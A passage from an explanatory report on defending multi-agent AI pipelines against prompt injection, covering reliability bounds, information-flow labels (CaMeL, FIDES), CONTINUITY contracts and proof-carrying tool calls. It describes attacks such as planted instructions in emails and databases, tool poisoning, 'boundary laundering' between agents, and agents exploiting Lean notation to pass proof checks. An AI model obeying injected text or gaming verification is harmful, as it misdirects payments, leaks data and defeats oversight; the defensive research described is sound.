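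3. Put a confidence interval around each rate, wide enough that all ten intervals are right at once with at least 95% confidence.
4. Among all the probabilities that fit these intervals, find those that make success by all four agents as rare as possible. That lowest value is the floor.

The lower bound on reliability holds however the agents depend on one another, as long as the test missions are drawn independently from the same mix of tasks that the pipeline will face.

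The researchers applied this to 717 missions with four workers that used the same model. The ten rates gave a floor of 24.55%. Adding the four rates at which each set of three workers succeeded together raised the floor to 41.16%. All four workers actually succeeded in 53.3% of the missions.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the limited number of missions. If the measured rates were exact, the worst case would be 0.508 with ten rates and 0.527 with fourteen. Running more missions would therefore narrow the gap more than refining the calculation would.

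If the company has run every agent together on the same missions, it can count how often all of them succeeded and put an ordinary confidence interval around that rate, without linear programming. For these 717 missions, the floor would be about 0.50. Linear programming is useful when different groups of agents have been tested together but the whole pipeline has not. It becomes impractical for long pipelines, because the number of success-and-failure patterns doubles with each added agent.

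Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence can mislead, though it seems simpler. The researchers constructed three components that each succeed 60% of the time, with each pair succeeding together 46.5% of the time. When a common model, the Gaussian copula, is fitted to these figures, the estimate is that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. The true rate in their construction was 33.0%. A floor based on the model was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions but only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number. The linear-programming floor was valid in every trial.

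Another problem arises when a team stops testing once the results look good, because an ordinary confidence interval assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance. The researchers offer a running score for this case. To certify that a pipeline succeeds more than 80% of the time, the team starts at 1, multiplies the score by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the chance of success on each mission is at most 80%, regardless of what happened on earlier missions, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can stop and certify the pipeline as soon as it does. In simulations of pipelines that succeeded exactly 80% of the time, this rule and five similar betting rules issued false certificates at most 4.7% of the time.

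### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues divide the problem by kind of safety check. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), they argue that an agent needs three separately certified layers. Their example is a care-home robot that visits residents and brings them water.

| Layer | What it checks | Information it needs | Example |
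|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan matches the request and the rules | The request and policies, before any observation | Reject a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | Whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may act | Sensor data | Block a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Whether each movement is safe | The robot's motion as it happens | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

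Each layer has a probabilistic contract, and its guarantee supplies the assumption of the next. If *U*, *O* and *F* are the events that the three layers keep their guarantees, then

P(safe) = P(*U*) · P(*O* | *U*) · P(*F* | *U* ∩ *O*).

This is the product rule with its conditional terms written out, so it does not require independence. The researchers illustrate it with layers whose overall rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The floor is then 0.77, and the product of the overall rates is 0.787. They also suppose that the second and third layers do better on plans that earlier layers have passed, with conditional rates of 0.94 and 0.96, which gives 0.857.

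Two of the paper's calculations need correcting. One is a tighter lower bound, which adds the chances of each pair of layers failing together to the simple floor. With a 2% chance for each pair, it comes to 0.77 + 0.06 = 0.83. But that counts one extra time any run in which all three layers fail, so the formula is actually an upper bound. The exact figure in the paper's own example is 0.826.

The example also gives 0.826 by one exact formula and 0.857 by another, but they cannot both be right for the same robot. A 2% chance that the user and operational layers fail together implies a conditional rate of 0.87 / 0.95, or about 0.916, for the operational layer, not 0.94.

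The argument that three layers are necessary rests on three requirements: the system must check authorisation before it acts, check the surroundings after observing them, and check movement while it happens. Bensalem and colleagues then prove that any design with fewer than three certified stages either breaks a requirement or "implicitly" contains all three inside one component.

That last clause removes most of what the claim would otherwise establish. Suppose one program approves the plan, later reads the sensors and then supervises the motors. This single component meets all three requirements, yet under the proof it counts as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. The proof therefore shows that three checks which need information from three different times must happen at three different times. Putting them in separate components is an engineering choice. The researchers' case for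 doing so is reasonable, because an outsider can more easily measure and audit a layer whose results are visible.

The number three also depends on the robot. The invoice pipeline involves no physical movement, so it doesn't need the functional layer unless the company uses that layer for something else. The pipeline still needs checks at several points in time, because a purchase order can change after the checker approves an invoice.

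Bensalem and colleagues limit their three-layer design to single agents and say that a system of several agents would need a further layer to trace instructions passed between agents back to an authorised person. In the invoice pipeline, their user layer doesn't cover a stranger's sentence that the reader agent copies into its record.

### When someone chooses the input

All these success rates are averages over some mix of tasks. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of input *x* in that mix, and *s*(*x*) the agent's chance of success on it. The measured rate estimates

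*p* = Σ *D*(*x*) · *s*(*x*),

summed over all inputs. An attacker doesn't draw an email from this mix. They look for an *x* with a low *s*(*x*), and a high average allows such inputs to exist as long as they are rare.

The average does limit failure on common inputs. Input *x* contributes *D*(*x*) · (1 − *s*(*x*)) to the overall failure rate, so its own failure rate can be at most (1 − *p*) / *D*(*x*). If the reader succeeds on 99.9% of ordinary emails, it can fail at most 10% of the time on a standard invoice form that makes up 1% of the mail. For a hostile email that would turn up once in a billion ordinary messages, the formula gives a limit of a million, which rules nothing out because a failure rate can't exceed 1. The reader could fail on that email every time and still have a success rate of 99.9%.

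Bensalem and colleagues cite a measurement in which language models failed to recognise 12.24% of requests outside their permitted subject when people asked directly, and 70.72% when the requests were disguised. The 0.90 for their operational layer assumes a purpose-built checker and no adversary. If that layer failed as often as the models did on disguised requests, its rate would be 0.29 and the floor for the robot would fall from 0.77 to 0.16.

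Testing with hostile inputs helps find weaknesses, but its result is also an average, taken over the attacks in the test. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments, one kind of wording succeeded almost three times as often as the average attack. An attacker who knew this would use that wording every time.

An attacker can also keep trying. If the pipeline resists a particular email 98% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

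The measured dependence between agents doesn't carry over either. Two checkers might fail independently on ordinary invoices, yet a single hostile sentence could fool both. The company would have paid for a second checker because of a 1% joint failure rate that doesn't apply to that sentence. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit each certificate to the mix of missions, the model versions and the arrangement of agents for which they measured it.

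To get a guarantee against an attacker, the company needs a bound on the lowest *s*(*x*), not on the average. It can't test every possible email, but it can enforce some conditions with code that treats them all the same way, such as the rule that account numbers come only from its own records. A false supplier name could still make the host look up the wrong record, so the company also needs to know where that name came from.

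## Can a record of origin and authority survive several hops?

The company can assume that any model that reads a hostile email may follow its instructions. It can then specify which data may influence which action and have ordinary code enforce those rules, instead of estimating how often models follow such emails. Even an attacker who finds wording that misleads the model every time cannot change the actions that the rules protect.

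In *information-flow control*, code outside the model labels each piece of data when it arrives, works out the labels of everything derived from it, and checks the labels before each tool call.

### Labels for an invoice

*SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of label that matter for agents. An *integrity* label records whether data is trustworthy enough to influence an action, and a *confidentiality* label records who may receive it.

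The simplest integrity labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted). Data derived from both trusted and untrusted sources is untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U. A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers, and only people permitted to read every source may read data derived from them. If Ann and Bo may read a purchase order, and Bo and Cy may read an email, only Bo may read a summary of both.

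In the invoice pipeline, the account number arrives in an outsider's email, so the host labels it U. The company requires the payment tool's destination to be labeled T. The reader copies the number into its record, the checker copies it into an approval, and the payer puts it in a payment call. The number keeps its U label at every step, so the host refuses the call regardless of how the three models interpreted the email.

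The host would refuse a correct account number too, because the label records where the number came from, not whether it is right. To pay a genuine invoice, the company needs a *release*, a decision by an authorised person or program to let one untrusted value influence one action. A program could release the number after finding it under the supplier's name in the company's records.

A release is still needed if the host looks up the account by the supplier's name, because the outsider's email determined which entry the host read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a tool's result the combined label of the data it read and the arguments it received, so this account number would also be U. A release rule could require that the order, supplier and account be linked in the company's records. An outsider could still trigger a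 payment, but only to a real supplier and for an order the company had placed.

Labels are harder to track through a language model, which reads its whole context as one sequence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how hard it is to decide which parts of that context to label separately. Giving the model's output the combined label of everything in its context is safe, but a single email would then make every later call by that model untrusted, and a payment agent that had read one could never pay anyone. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

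### CaMeL and FIDES within one agent

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A *planning model* reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program. It never sees what the tools return.
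2. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program asks for. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, records which values each value depends on, and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

For an invoice in dollars, the planning model might write this program:

```python
email = read_email("invoice-1042")
inv = quarantined_model("Extract order number, account, amount", email)
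order = get_order(inv.order_number)
if inv.amount <= order.limit:
    pay(invoice="1042", account=inv.account, amount=inv.amount)
```

A hostile sentence in the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong account or amount, or change whether the condition in the fourth line is true. But it could not add a second payment, because the program was written before the quarantined model read the email. The interpreter also tracks that `inv.account` depends on the email, so a policy requiring a trusted account would stop the payment.

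FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted or more confidential, the host stores the data and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading the data. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the data, with the answer restricted to, say, yes or no. A policy may let such an answer influence an action, since the answer cannot carry an instruction. The model can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the trust and confidentiality label of the contents.

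Before each call, FIDES compares labels with the tool's policy. Let ℓ be the label of the context in which the model chose the call, and ℓᵢ the label of argument *i*. The policy sets limits π and πᵢ. With T ⊑ U meaning that T is at least as trusted as U, the call may go ahead only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*.

The company could set the payment tool's limit to T for the decision to pay, the account and the amount, and to U for a free-text reference that appears on the supplier's bank statement. The payer could then copy the reference from the invoice.

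Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted prompt injections. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them switched on. The zero follows from the design, since the policies block the calls that the attacks need. The cost appears in the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them:

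| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids if the file is untrusted. Other failures happened because the model confused variable names or opened variables it didn't need to read. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%.

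CaMeL shows a similar trade-off in two reruns on AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), with CaMeL's policies switched on, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and it completed 40.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 87.0% for the same model without a defence. Each paper compares CaMeL with the researchers' own system, and the results depend on the model and the policies.

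On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced completion less for stronger models. The average drop was 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They set no policies on the data in tool calls, so these drops reflect only the effect of planning without seeing the data.

### Counting the approvals

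Completion rates may understate the value of labels, because many ordinary agents need a person to approve each consequential call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without human approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks this way, FIDES 50.1%, and their system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

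Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies so it can look for a plan the policies allow. The agent can also ask the user to *endorse* some untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But endorsing the email also marks any hostile sentence in it as trusted, so the user has to read all of it first.

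According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES became an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework in May. By default, the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgot to label the mail tool would get no protection from hostile emails.

CaMeL and FIDES also trust tool descriptions, so neither protects against tool poisoning. A company could label the currency server's description as untrusted. But FIDES combines the labels of all the tool definitions with the label of the conversation, so every call the payer made would then be untrusted. The company would still need to keep the currency tool out of the payer's context.

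The confidentiality guarantee in FIDES has a gap as well. Suppose an agent pays a supplier early only if a secret cash balance is high enough. The payment contains no secret data, but the supplier can infer something about the balance from the payment's timing. Costa and colleagues chose to allow such indirect leaks because preventing them would block too many ordinary tasks.

### Protected agents can fail together

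Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in each agent does not make the whole system secure. In one experiment, a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

The database agent and the coordinator both ran the programs they would have run without the attack, because their planning models never received the planted text. But the coordinator's program put the summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model received the planted instruction and added an email to its program. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes trusted when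 it crosses from one agent to another.

The checker in the invoice pipeline could make the same mistake by inserting the supplier's note into its request to the payer. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request in two:

```python
payer(
    message="Pay the approved amount to the approved account.",
    variables={"account": account, "amount": amount, "note": inv.note},
)
```

The payer's planning model reads only `message`, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's result. The variables keep their labels, so the payer's own policies still apply to them.

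The researchers adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small, but the remaining attacks that multi-CaMeL stopped were all cases of boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, which may mean only that these fixed attacks were too weak for it. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

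Multi-CaMeL covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from only one other agent. Its interpreter can also miss a dependency created by a condition. If a program chooses account A when an email contains the word "urgent" and account B otherwise, the chosen account may keep the label T even though the email determined the choice.

Labels can disappear in other ways. An agent framework that passes the full conversation by default may send the untrusted text without its labels. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that information about origins often survives handoffs poorly, so later agents cannot trace where a value came from. Labels can also be lost when data is stored. In a test in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), one session saved a confidential forecast to memory and a later session put it in a report. FIDES tracked labels only within a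 session, so it could not connect the two.

Labels can travel in messages if both sides support them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that put labels in MCP's `_meta` field. GitHub's server can mark text from public repositories as untrusted and text from private ones as private. In the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated, the agent had read both kinds, so a client enforcing these labels could have stopped it from posting the private text in public. But the labels were not yet part of MCP, and a client that doesn't recognise them ignores them.

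Some systems relax the strict rule that everything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses semantic labels, which depend on how well the system annotates each text. In tests where the danger was visible only across several agents, it completed 88 to 92% of tasks, but 10 to 19% of attacks succeeded. A company might accept that attack success rate for drafting reports but is unlikely to accept it for payments.

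### A valid signature on the wrong account

Keeping the labels intact is not enough if a component changes the action itself. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, illustrate this with a payment to an *alias*, a short name that stands for a bank account. In the invoice pipeline, it could happen like this:

1. A *gateway*, the program that authorises payments, approves $4,995 to the alias `supplier:brandt`.
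2. An *adapter*, which converts approved requests into the format the payment server needs, looks up the alias. It should find account 3391, but through a fault or an attack it writes 7720.
3. The adapter signs the converted request.
4. The payment server confirms that the signature is valid and that the adapter may use the payment tool. It pays account 7720.

The signature proves that the adapter wrote the request and that nobody changed it afterwards. A permit limited to one exact payment would not help if the company issued it after step 2, because the permit would name account 7720. Checking the account against the approved list would help only if 7720 did not belong to another supplier. No check connects the alias that the gateway approved with the account that received the money.

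Zheng and Yang call this kind of failure *security-context discontinuity*. A fact needed to justify an action gets lost, changed or attached to something else between two controls, even if each control works correctly on its own.

### A contract for each hop

In CONTINUITY, their proposed remedy, each component has a contract with four parts, *C* = (*A*, *G*, *P*, *M*). The adapter's contract could be:

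| Part | Meaning | For the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, assumptions | What earlier components must have established | The gateway authorised this payment |
| *G*, guarantees | What later components may rely on afterwards | The request is in the payment server's standard form |
| *P*, preserved fields | What must stay the same | The invoice number, the amount and the payer's identity |
| *M*, permitted transformations | What may change, and how the new value must relate to the old one | The alias may become an account number if the supplier directory links the two |

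Assume-guarantee contracts in general could express *P* and *M* as part of the guarantee, but listing them separately lets a program compare the request before and after each hop and reject any change the contract doesn't permit.

For a permitted change, the adapter must supply a *witness*, a record signed by the supplier directory. It contains the alias, the account number, the task, the component making the change and an expiry time. A separate verifier checks that the alias matches the approved request and that the account number matches the converted request. The adapter cannot produce a witness for account 7720 because it does not have the directory's signing key.

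CONTINUITY handles untrusted data with signed releases. Each release covers one exact value from one source, for one field of one action within one task. It has an expiry and a condition on the value, such as a maximum amount. The company could release account 3391, taken from the email for invoice 1042, as the destination for that invoice's payment. Nobody could use that release to pay account 7720, even if 7720 were on the approved list.

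### When the contracts combine

Zheng and Yang prove that the controls protect the whole path if seven conditions hold:

1. **The origin is authentic.** Trusted parties sign the original request and a grant that limits what the task may do, such as which tools it may use and how much it may pay.
2. **The contracts fit together.** The grant or an earlier component's guarantee discharges each component's assumptions.
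3. **Changes are accounted for.** Every component leaves the security-relevant fields unchanged or supplies a valid witness for the change.
4. **Authority does not grow.** No component can widen its own permissions or mark untrusted data as trusted. An untrusted value needs a release before it can set a protected field.
5. **The permit matches the action.** The final permit covers the exact payment, including the tool, account and amount.
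6. **The permit is still valid.** Immediately before the payment, a final check confirms that the permit is current and unused, and that nobody has revoked it.
7. **There is no way around the check.** Every route that could produce a payment passes through it.

The alias example violates the third condition. The sixth condition also addresses the case where an MCP client loses its connection and resends a payment call. Each payment keeps the same key when the client retries, so the final check can return the earlier receipt instead of paying again.

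The proof follows the request one hop at a time. The first condition makes the starting point valid. If the request is valid before a hop, the second, third and fourth conditions keep it valid afterwards. The last three ensure that the payment is the one the verified request describes. The proof also assumes that nobody can forge a signature.

A second theorem shows that a later check cannot make up for a lost label. Suppose the adapter drops the record that an account number came from an email. A payment to a trusted account and a payment to an untrusted one can then look identical to every later component. Those components must either refuse both payments or risk accepting the untrusted one, unless they can recover the label from an authentic source. A record of origin and authority can survive any number of hops, but only if every hop preserves it or supplies evidence for a change.

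### Testing CONTINUITY

Zheng and Yang wrote 32 classes of fault, such as a changed destination, an expired release and a reused permit. They placed each fault in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents) and generated 20 variants of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attack instances. They ran the full system and several incomplete ones that they had built for comparison:

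| Configuration | Attack instances that caused harm |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% |
| Gateway check that also tracks data origins | 84.4% |
| Permit for the exact final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway check and final permit together | 65.6% |
| Full CONTINUITY | 0% |

The full system also completed all 700 harmless tasks, including 300 that used released outside data. Two hundred tasks lacked a necessary release, and the system referred all of them for further review. Checking the evidence for a request took a median of 4.2 milliseconds.

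The test shows that the code enforces the rules Zheng and Yang designed. They founded the security company ZAST.AI, and they wrote both the faults and the defence. The test is deterministic and involves no language model. Its attacks start from the assumption that a model has already proposed something harmful.

The 65.6% is 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, so a different list of faults would give a different percentage. The incomplete configurations are also not existing products. The figure therefore does not predict how often real attacks would succeed, but the comparison does show that a gateway check and an exact permit can both work while the step between them remains unprotected.

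Zheng and Yang also removed checks one at a time. When they stopped tracking the origin of each field, 24 of the 128 combinations caused harm again. Letting one route bypass the final check also caused harm in 24 combinations. Removing the rule against growing authority had no effect, because other checks caught the same faults.

### What the company still has to trust

The guarantee holds only if certain parts of the system, called the *trusted base*, work as intended. In CONTINUITY, these include the supplier directory, the verifier, the final check and the parties that sign grants and releases.

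A trusted source can be wrong. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change Brandt's account number in the directory, the directory will sign a witness for the fraudster's account. Every check will pass and the company will pay the wrong person, though investigators could later use the evidence to trace how it happened.

The company must also cover every route to a payment, because an agent might bypass the payment tool by using the bank's website or running a script. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that CaMeL and FIDES check calls within the agent's loop and cannot detect effects produced through a command line or another program. The company could block those routes in the operating system, or give the payment credentials only to the final check.

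CONTINUITY also depends on a complete record of the model's inputs. It can verify that nobody has altered the list of sources, but not that the host listed every text it put in the context.

Finally, independent organisations must agree on whom to trust. The company could keep its own list of trusted keys for its staff and its supplier directory. But if the document vendor and the accounting firm run their agents on their own servers, all three organisations need to agree on who may sign grants and releases, what the fields mean, and how to revoke a stolen key. A thief with the adapter's key could act only as the adapter, within the limits of its contract, but one with a key for signing grants could authorise a new task with much wider limits. Later checks would treat that task as legitimate until someone revoked the key.

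Zheng and Yang's prototype keeps its trust settings in one place and leaves agreement between organisations to future systems. Organisations would also need to cooperate on testing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that they evaluate their connected agents together in a shared environment, because no participant can evaluate the whole system alone.

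## Can an untrusted agent be made to prove that each action keeps the contract?

In the systems described so far, the company's own software works out whether an action is allowed. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives that work to the agent. Before a tool call can run, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps the contract, and a program outside the agent's control checks the proof. The company doesn't need to trust the agent or know which language model it uses.

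The idea comes from *proof-carrying code*. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) showed how the core of an operating system could safely run a program from an untrusted source. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and each program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) explains that the recipient works out what must be proved, then checks the proof with a simple program. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

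A proof about ordinary code covers every later run. Nobody can prove in advance what a language model will do, so Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for each call instead.

### One call through the gate

The parties, such as a company and a firm whose agent it hires, first agree on a formal contract. It contains *clauses* that must hold at all times, such as a spending limit, and usually a *goal*, such as a completed booking. It also lists the tools the agent may use and gives a *tool model* for each, which is a formal description of what the tool can do.

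The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the *Airlock*, which controls its access to tools. One call goes like this:

1. The Airlock shows the agent a view of the current *state*, the record of everything the contract depends on. The view may hide some of it.
2. The agent chooses a call and attaches a proof, which a separate program may have written.
3. The Airlock derives the statement that the proof must establish, called the *obligation*, from the clauses, the tool model and the view.
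4. The Airlock checks the proof.
5. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call and returns the result. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason, much as a programmer receives an error message from a compiler.

The Airlock has to derive the obligation itself, because an agent that supplied its own could redefine the notation so that the obligation looked right but was trivially true. Ciliberto and colleagues use the language Lean, and they cite a case in which agents exploited notation this way in another system that accepted Lean proofs. The *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes a tool that guards against related tricks, such as adding an axiom.

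In the worked example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and it later tries to send the family's passport to a stranger, following instructions in an email. The Airlock refuses both calls because the hotel has no qualifying rating and the recipient is not approved. It does this without detecting the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

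### A budget for the payer

Suppose the company runs the payer in an Airlock and limits its payments to $12,000 a month. The Airlock keeps a ledger with the invoice number, account and amount of each payment. The entries so far add up to $7,000. If *b* is the total in the ledger, the clause *C* is

*b* ≤ 12,000.

The tool model for pay(*i*, *a*, *m*) allows two states during and after the call: the ledger is unchanged, or it has one new entry for *m* dollars. Write *D*(*s*, *s*′) if the tool model allows state *s*′ during or after a call that starts in state *s*. The obligation is that, for every *s* that fits the agent's view and satisfies *C*,

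- *D*(*s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′, and
- *C* holds in every such *s*′.

Without the requirement for at least one *s*′, a call that the tool model did not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no state in which *C* could fail.

For this payment, the unchanged ledger already satisfies the clause. The obligation is therefore just 7,000 + *m* ≤ 12,000.

| Proposed call | Statement to prove | Outcome |
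|---|---|---|
| pay(1042, 3391, 4995) | 11,995 ≤ 12,000 | The payer proves it by arithmetic, and the call runs |
| pay(1042, 3391, 5040) | 12,040 ≤ 12,000 | The statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the call |

The second amount is the one the payer calculated earlier, when it looked up the exchange rate again. The company could add its three original requirements as clauses. The payer would then also have to prove that the account is approved, that the amount is within the order and that the ledger has no entry for invoice 1042.

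The proof must also hold for every total that is consistent with what the payer can see. If the view showed only that the total was between $7,000 and $7,100, the payer would have to prove that 7,100 + 4,995 ≤ 12,000. That is false, so the Airlock would refuse the payment even if it actually fits the budget.

The state can also change while the agent writes its proof. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock runs its own *control step*, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. Each request specifies how many control steps may pass before the call runs, and its proof must cover every state those steps could produce.

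An agent under such a contract has more freedom than one under fixed limits. Ciliberto and colleagues consider three hotel nights with a total budget of €2,000. A limit of €600 a night would protect the budget, but it would also rule out spending €900, €500 and €500, which is within budget. The researchers prove that any safe rule using the same view and tool models can allow only calls whose obligations are true, so none can allow more than the obligation itself does.

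A short program could test the same inequality for the payer without a proof, much as ContrAgent tests its rules with automata. Proofs are more useful when a clause requires reasoning about many possible outcomes, or when no program can decide every case.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 works. Checking a formal proof is similar, because the proof lists the steps that lead to a conclusion and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from fixed rules.

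Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe how Lean uses a small trusted *kernel* to check proofs from untrusted sources. The agent can therefore use any method to find a proof, including another language model, without adding that method to the trusted base.

The agent may have to search for a long time to find a proof. Some contracts produce obligations that no single algorithm can decide in every case, although the Airlock can still check a proof of any particular one. If the agent cannot find a proof in time, the Airlock blocks the call, even if it would have been harmless. An invoice may then go unpaid, but the contract's clauses still hold.

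Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the necessary proofs, how long this takes or what it costs, so it is unclear whether an agent can get much work done this way.

### Commitment and completion

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees.

**Commitment** means that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, including while a call is running. Commitment holds for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs, because the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, each operation preserves them throughout, and the next operation starts where the last one ended.

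**Completion** means that a standard contract can end only as agreed. It never starts if its starting conditions are not met. Only after the agent proves that it has reached the goal does the Airlock run the agreed settlement, for example by releasing money held for the agent's owner, and the client cannot veto it. Without that proof, the Airlock can terminate the contract, for example at a deadline, and refund the client.

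If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts either settlement or termination by then. Completion does not guarantee that the agent will finish the job, and an outside payment service could still fail to complete the transfer.

These guarantees need several assumptions:

| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail for the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent can affect the protected system only through calls that the Airlock runs | The payer also has a login for the bank's website |
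| Coverage | The tool model allows every state that the tool can produce | A retry adds a second ledger entry, which the model does not allow |
| Fidelity | The recorded state continues to describe the world correctly | The payment service charges a fee that is not in the ledger |
| Adequacy | If the record is correct and the clauses hold, the company has the protection it wanted | The clauses limit the total but not who receives it |
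| Correct enforcement | The checker, the Airlock and its control step work as specified | A bug changes the amount after the proof check |

Commitment for the recorded state does not need fidelity or adequacy. They connect that state to real payments and to what the company wants.

None of the assumptions requires the agent to be honest or to resist prompt injection. The currency server's poisoned description could still make the payer propose a payment to an attacker, but it could not make a false obligation true. The clauses do not prevent the description from distracting the payer from valid invoices.

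Isolation is necessary here because a more detailed tool model cannot always make up for uncontrolled access. If the payer could spend money through the bank's website at any time, an accurate model would have to allow for overspending during every call, so the payer could never prove that a call was safe. If the website payments did not appear in the ledger, the ledger would no longer describe the account, and changing the tool model would not help.

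Isolation must also cover confidential data. If the agent's language model runs on an outside provider's servers, the provider receives whatever the agent sends to the model, even if every tool call has a valid proof.

### A tool model can be wrong too

Suppose the payment service adds a $25 fee to the $4,995 payment. The ledger shows $11,995, but the company has spent $12,020. The proof was valid and the Airlock worked correctly, but the description of the payment tool was wrong.

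This brings back the problem of trusting a tool's description. A formal tool model can fail to match the tool, just like the prose descriptions that Shi and colleagues checked. But the model is precise enough to test, and the Airlock's checker cannot treat it as an instruction.

A tool model can also be conservative, meaning that it may allow outcomes that never happen. If the company knows that fees are at most $25, the Airlock can add $25 to each ledger entry. The payer must then prove that 7,000 + *m* + 25 ≤ 12,000, so it can pay at most $4,975. The company would have to raise the budget to allow the $4,995 payment.

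Ciliberto and colleagues separate what the company can prove about its own software from what it must accept about the payment service. For each payment, they require

amount charged ≤ limit sent to the service ≤ amount in the ledger.

The company can establish the right-hand inequality by checking its own code and access controls. The Airlock must hold the payment credentials, record each payment before contacting the service, and never remove the entry. The service might charge the account before its reply arrives, so even a request that times out stays in the ledger.

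Only the payment service can ensure that it never charges more than the limit, so the company must either get evidence from the service or accept the risk.

Likewise, an authenticated message from the currency server proves only that the server reported a rate of 1.11, not that the rate was right.

The contract can also be wrong. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel but forget to require matching dates. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using agents to draft clauses and look for unwanted outcomes that satisfy them. The parties would still have to decide whether the clauses expressed their intentions. In *The proof is in the spec*, a blog post from a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

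### Combining capability modules

Writing and justifying tool models for every contract would be a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose *capability modules*. Each module packages tools with their models, a description of how the tools' records relate to the world, and proofs of coverage and fidelity under stated conditions. Contracts with different budgets could then use the same payment module.

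Suppose the company combines a payment module with a module for exchange-rate quotes. While the payer makes a payment, the quote module waits. Its *idle model* describes what can change during that time. For example, a quote may expire, but its rate stays the same. The combined tool model allows a change only if the payment model allows the payment part and the idle model allows the quote part:

*D*((*s*₁, *s*₂), (*s*₁′, *s*₂′)) ⇔ *D*_pay(*s*₁, *s*₁′) ∧ *D*_idle(*s*₂, *s*₂′).

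Under the composition theorem, modules keep their coverage and fidelity when combined, as long as they have separate states and are compatible. Modules are compatible when using one affects another only in ways the other's model allows. This applies the idea behind Jones's rely and guarantee conditions to tools.

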